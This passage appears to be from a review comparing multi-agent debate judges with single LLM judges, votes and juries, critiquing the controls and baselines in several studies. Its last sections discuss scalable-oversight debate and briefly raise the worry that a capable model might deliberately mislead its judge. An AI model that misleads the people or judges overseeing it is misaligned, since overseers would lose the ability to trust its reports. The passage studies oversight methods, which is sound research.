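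| Hu and colleagues, proof | Vote on the debaters' first verdicts | Higher, under the proof's assumptions | Yes | Yes | No, debate uses more |

No debate in the table beats a vote that had the same model, the same information and a demonstrably equal budget. The CourtGuard result by Suleymanov and colleagues comes closest, in a setup where the debaters were given retrieved policies to read.

### Small models marking answers

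Laddha and colleagues ran the largest test of small debate judges. Their judges marked 64,824 student answers in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and a program supplied the correct marks. When the three agents' first verdicts differed, each agent read the others' verdicts and reasons, criticised them and its own, and revised. A majority vote settled any disagreement that remained after the last round.

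In five of the debates, all three agents ran on the same model, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the program.

| Model | One quick verdict | One reasoned verdict | Debate | Debate minus reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15 | 65.53 | 62.96 | −2.57 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.92 | 76.37 | 75.59 | −0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.92 | 79.91 | 78.01 | −1.90 |
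| Phi-4-mini | 88.22 | 87.61 | 86.92 | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56 | 87.81 | 87.04 | −0.77 |

Every debate did worse than a single reasoned verdict, even though each debate made at least three calls per item. The differences are small, but even the smallest is about 450 verdicts, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Unreadable replies don't explain them either, because the debates produced readable verdicts about as often as the single judges, or more often.

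For the three smallest models, how effective debate appears depends heavily on the baseline. Their debates beat the quick verdict by 4 to 20 points, so using only that baseline would have made debate look very effective. But prompting for reasoning before the verdict in a single call improves on the quick verdict by even more.

### Why these debates lost

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread. In the Qwen3-4B debates where the agents disagreed at first, wrong peers swayed a correct agent 35–40% of the time. They attribute this to the agent losing confidence in its answer when it faces two opposing arguments.

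But in a team of three, an agent with two opponents is already in the minority and would have lost a vote too. Debate does worse than a vote only when one wrong agent persuades at least one of two right ones. The 35–40% figure doesn't separate these cases, and there is no matching figure for how often right agents persuaded wrong ones.

The researchers could help to settle this by taking a majority vote of the agents' stored first verdicts, which come from the same prompt as the single judge's reasoned verdict. This would need no new model calls. If the vote beat the final result, the exchange between the agents lowered the score. If it scored just as low, the cause would be something else, such as the temperatures.

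The temperatures are a concern for Qwen3-4B because the single judge ran at 0.6 with thinking switched on, while the debaters ran at 0, 0.4 and 0.9. The comparison is cleaner for Phi-4-mini, which has no thinking mode. Its single judge ran at temperature 0, so one of the three debaters started from essentially the same verdict as the single judge.

The prompts also differ in a way that may hurt the debate. The single judge's prompt says to look only at the student's final answer and ignore the working. The prompt for the later debate rounds omits this instruction and tells the agents to look for errors in reasoning. This refers to the reasoning behind the agents' judgments, but an agent could easily start criticising the student's working too. The program marks only the final answer, so rejecting a correct answer for its flawed working counts as an error. A rerun with the missing instruction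 restored would take little work and be worthwhile.

The mixed teams did worse. The team of Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.52% in debate, 3.29 points below Qwen3-4B alone and 1.44 points below Qwen3-1.7B alone. The other mixed team, made up of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 83.89%, 2.07 points below its strongest member. Both teams still beat the average of their members, by 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the common practice of comparing a team with its average member would have shown a gain from debate in both cases.

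### What one call could have achieved

The single judges in the table aren't the best available on these models. The same study reports two improvements for Qwen3-4B that take little compute, and each raises its score by more than the debate lowered it.

One option is to choose between quick and reasoned verdicts by subject. Laddha and colleagues found that quick verdicts did better on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges they tested both ways, while reasoned verdicts did better on general tasks for 8 of the 13. Qwen3-4B shows both effects. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school arithmetic problems, its accuracy fell from 97.74% with a quick verdict to 91.59% with reasoning. On WinoGrande, which tests working out what an ambiguous word refers to, its accuracy rose from 71.43% to 94.55%.

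The researchers think long reasoning about arithmetic can lead a judge to follow a student's plausible working and accept the wrong answer. WinoGrande questions, by contrast, take several steps to resolve. If Qwen3-4B gave quick verdicts on the three mathematics sets and reasoned ones on the other five, its combined published score would be 90.0%, about 3 points above the debate. This choice uses the test results, but it is a single choice between two settings on more than 30,000 mathematics items, so luck can't explain much of the gain.

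The other improvement came from a robustness test in which the researchers gave the judges six personas meant to distort their verdicts, such as a harsh reviewer or a forgiving teacher. With quick verdicts, all six raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy, from 87.56% to between 88.35% and 89.74%. Even with the least helpful persona, the judge scored 1.3 points higher than the Qwen3-4B debate, using one call and a reply of at most ten tokens.

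Personas didn't help every model, and a persona that barely affected one model could make another much less accurate. The forgiving teacher lowered Llama-3.1-8B's quick accuracy from 86.79% to 76.59%, and the harsh reviewer lowered Phi-4-mini's reasoned accuracy from 87.61% to 75.70%. Qwen3-14B's quick accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% with all six personas.

### Juries and the ceiling on accuracy

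A jury combines separate verdicts from different models without discussion. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-judge juries from their five best judges. The best jury (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) scored 89.61%, while Phi-4 alone scored 89.55%, a difference of about 39 verdicts. Only three of the ten juries beat their strongest member.

The researchers conclude that the best judges share most of their mistakes, but some of these may be errors by the marking program instead. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the reasoned verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the program 87.86% of the time, compared with 87.98% for the much larger Phi-4-Reasoning. Most of the other strong judges also agreed with it close to 88% of the time. Comparing a student's choice with a reference answer should be nearly trivial for these models, so it would be odd for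 them all to get about one answer in eight wrong.

We would expect this pattern if the program often misread which option the student had chosen. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program can misclassify answers, but they expect such errors to be rare and mention them only for mathematical and numerical formats. Reading 100 of the ARC-Easy disagreements would show how often the program is wrong. If it is wrong on many of them, neither a debate nor a jury could have improved much on these questions, and the results are weaker evidence about either method than they seem.

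These debates also cover only right-or-wrong marking, and the best single judge for that task isn't necessarily the best for scoring quality. Phi-4 came first among the 16 judges at marking answers but ninth at rating chatbot conversations, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.215 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.570 for Phi-4-Reasoning. An experimenter who tests debate on open-ended scoring should choose the control's model and reasoning mode to suit that task. The researchers expect debate to be more useful there.

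### Debate and consistency

Feng and colleagues tested debate on open-ended answers, measuring consistency rather than agreement with people. Their judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. Inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set, where they are much closer in quality.

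The debate was *ChatEval* with a critic, a psychologist and a scientist speaking in turn over two rounds, so it took six calls where a single judge takes one. The researchers compared it with a single judge, and their baseline figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for judges that must give a verdict with no explanation. The same study also has results for judges that explain first, which makes a fairer comparison with debaters who write out arguments:

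| Model and answers | Verdict only | Explanation, then verdict | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, easy | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard | 0.649 | 0.413 | 0.518 |

Debate does better than the verdict-only single judge in only one of the four comparisons, the hard set with the larger model. When the single judge explains itself before giving a verdict, debate does worse in all four.

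The researchers also tried one round instead of two, a member of the general public in place of the psychologist, and agents that write at the same time instead of in turn. They report that every version was still clearly worse than the single judge. They didn't test the three roles without the discussion, though, so the roles may explain some of the worse performance.

The Qwen3-4B debate had an inconsistency rate of 0.651 on the hard set, worse than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss between the two answers. Either the debate often favours whichever answer comes first (or second), or it declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other. If a preference for one position is the main cause, combining the verdicts from both orders might shrink the debate's disadvantage considerably.

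### Does inconsistency mean more errors?

These results don't directly show that debate lowers accuracy, but Feng and colleagues found that less consistent models tended to make more errors. Across thirteen single models, the rank correlation between inconsistency and the error rate on human-labelled comparisons was 0.80 on one benchmark and 0.89 on another. These correlations are strong, but they come from comparing different models and may not hold when the same model judges alone and then in a debate.

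If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. The researchers count the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the verdicts on a question to fit a single ranking. Each question has 30 verdicts (15 pairs in two orders). On the hard set, the Qwen3-4B debate's verdicts needed 10.05 changes on average, and the verdict-only judge's needed 5.85. If a correct ranking exists, at least 33% of the debate's verdicts and 19% of the verdict-only judge's must be wrong. Both figures are minimums, so the verdict-only judge's true error rate could still be higher than the debate's.

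Feng and colleagues present two debates to explain the decline. In one, the agents compare two answers about tektites, glassy stones formed by meteorite impacts. Alice's first message contains the false claim that no evidence links tektites to the Chicxulub impact, and it rejects the answer that mentions the link. Bob's and Carol's messages accept the claim, and the debate ends with the wrong verdict. The researchers attribute the error to Alice's confident tone and the anchoring effect of speaking first.

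Alice's mistake came before any discussion, however, so a single judge could have made it too. Bob and Carol might have disagreed with her if they had given separate verdicts. A more basic fault in the transcripts is that judges agree with themselves. In her second message, Alice agrees with "Alice, Bob, and Carol", and in the other debate Bob's second message has him agreeing with Bob. A model that can't keep track of which messages are its own will get little from a debate, and clearer labels in the prompt might help.

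Juries did better in this study. A jury of three strong models had an inconsistency of 0.067 on the easy set and 0.245 on the hard set, compared with 0.072 and 0.250 for its best member. A jury of three weaker models had 0.116 and 0.400, compared with 0.133 and 0.415 for its best member. Feng and colleagues compared the juries with judges that explained their verdicts, a harder baseline than the one used for debate. The gains are small for three times as many calls, and the study has no control in which the best member votes three times.

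### The case for debate over voting

Hu and colleagues make the most developed argument that a debate judge should beat a vote. They report significant gains in accuracy over majority voting on a range of benchmarks and models, and support these with a proof. In their debates, the agents give separate verdicts, then read the debate so far and answer again until they all agree or reach the maximum number of rounds. If they never agree, a majority vote decides.

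The proof treats each agent as weighing different interpretations of the item, one of which is right. After reading the responses z₁ to zₙ, an agent's belief in an interpretation θ of the item x is proportional to

P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ).

An interpretation gains support if it makes the item and the other agents' responses more likely. Each response counts as separate evidence, and a good argument can count for more than a bad one, whereas a vote gives every verdict the same weight.

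Suppose there are two interpretations, equally likely at first, and the item itself favours the right one by 1.5 to 1. Before reading anything else, an agent gives the right interpretation a 60% chance. Now one response favours it by 3 to 1, and two responses favour the wrong one by 3 to 1 each. The odds become

1.5 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.5,

so the agent's belief in the right interpretation falls to 33%. If the one good response had favoured it by 20 to 1, the odds would have been 3.3 and the belief 77%. In this model, a debate can rescue a correct minority if the minority's arguments are much stronger than the majority's.

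The proof assumes only that at least one first-round response fits the right interpretation better than it fits any other, even slightly. Hu and colleagues state that agents who read a set of responses containing such a response will be right more often than agents who read a set without one. The example shows that this is not true in general. Three uninformative responses would have left the agent at 60%, while one helpful response and two misleading ones lowered it to 33%. The result needs a further condition on how strong the good argument is, and an experiment has to test whether small models can recognise a strong argument.

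The proof also assumes that, given an interpretation, the agents' responses are independent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases, but they consider it reasonable when agents write at the same time. But agents that run on the same small model are likely to share biases, and after the first round they have all read the same messages. An agent that treats three copies of the same mistake as separate evidence will become too confident in it.

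Even if the proof holds, it only compares the debate's final result with a vote on the agents' first verdicts, which can take fewer calls. Suppose five agents agree at once on half the items and need two more rounds on the rest. The debate then makes an average of 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 calls per item, while the vote makes 5. A control with ten votes per item would show whether the extra rounds were worthwhile, but the proof doesn't cover that comparison.

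### Stopping the debate

Hu and colleagues also propose saving calls by stopping the debate once further rounds no longer change the results. After each round, they count how many judges are right on each item and fit a curve to these counts. The curve combines two groups, which allows for some judges being more careful than others. The debate stops when the curves for successive rounds are nearly the same.

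As defined, the method requires the correct labels, which a user who needs a judge wouldn't have. In practice, an experimenter would have to choose the stopping round on labelled development data and keep it fixed for the test.

*JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports that multi-agent judging improves small judges. According to the overview of related work by Laddha and colleagues, it tests eight judge models on five benchmarks and includes debate, but not majority voting or an analysis of token budgets. If that is right, then even if the gains are real, they could come from combining several verdicts rather than from debate. The first control to add would be a majority vote by the same models.

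### When the debaters know more than the judge

In all the comparisons so far, the judge had the same information as the debaters, except for CourtGuard's retrieved policies. Other research gives the debaters more information than the judge, to test whether a weak judge can supervise stronger models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a long story. Only the debaters could read the story, and they could quote from it. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Human judges reached 88% and 60%.

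The judge without a debate is a poor control here because it hasn't seen the story and has to guess. Collecting more votes from it wouldn't reveal what happens in the story. Giving it the story would unfairly favor it, because the experiment is about judges that can't read or understand all the evidence. The control needs to give the judge the same information as the debate, without an opposing debater.

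The right control is therefore a single adviser that runs on the same model as the debaters, has the same access to the story and the same ability to quote it, and argues for one answer. It should also write as much as the two debaters combined. If each debater writes three turns of 150 tokens, the judge reads 900 tokens of argument. An adviser that writes three turns of 150 tokens would supply only 450, and debate could outperform the adviser just because it included more quotations.

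The experimenter also has to decide which answer the adviser defends. Suppose the judge accepts the adviser's answer 90% of the time when it is right, and rejects it 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the experimenter assigns the answer at random between two options, the judge is right

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

of the time. If the adviser chooses for itself and picks the right answer 85% of the time, the judge is right

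0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81%

of the time. A debate that reached 76% would beat the first adviser by 16 points and lose to the second by 5.

Random assignment suits researchers worried that a capable model might deliberately mislead its judge, while free choice suits those who want the most accurate judgments from models that are usually trying to be right. A study that reports only random assignment can overstate how well debate would serve the second purpose, so running both is worthwhile.

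*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a single adviser and with a judge answering alone. On every kind of task tested, debate beat an adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also beat the judge alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when they didn't. These mixed results fit the other comparisons of debate judges, where the judge already has the item and the debaters have little to tell it.

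An adviser that presents the best case for each answer would be another useful control. Like the separate critic and defender suggested for HAJailBench, it would show whether the judge benefits from the replies or just from seeing both sides.
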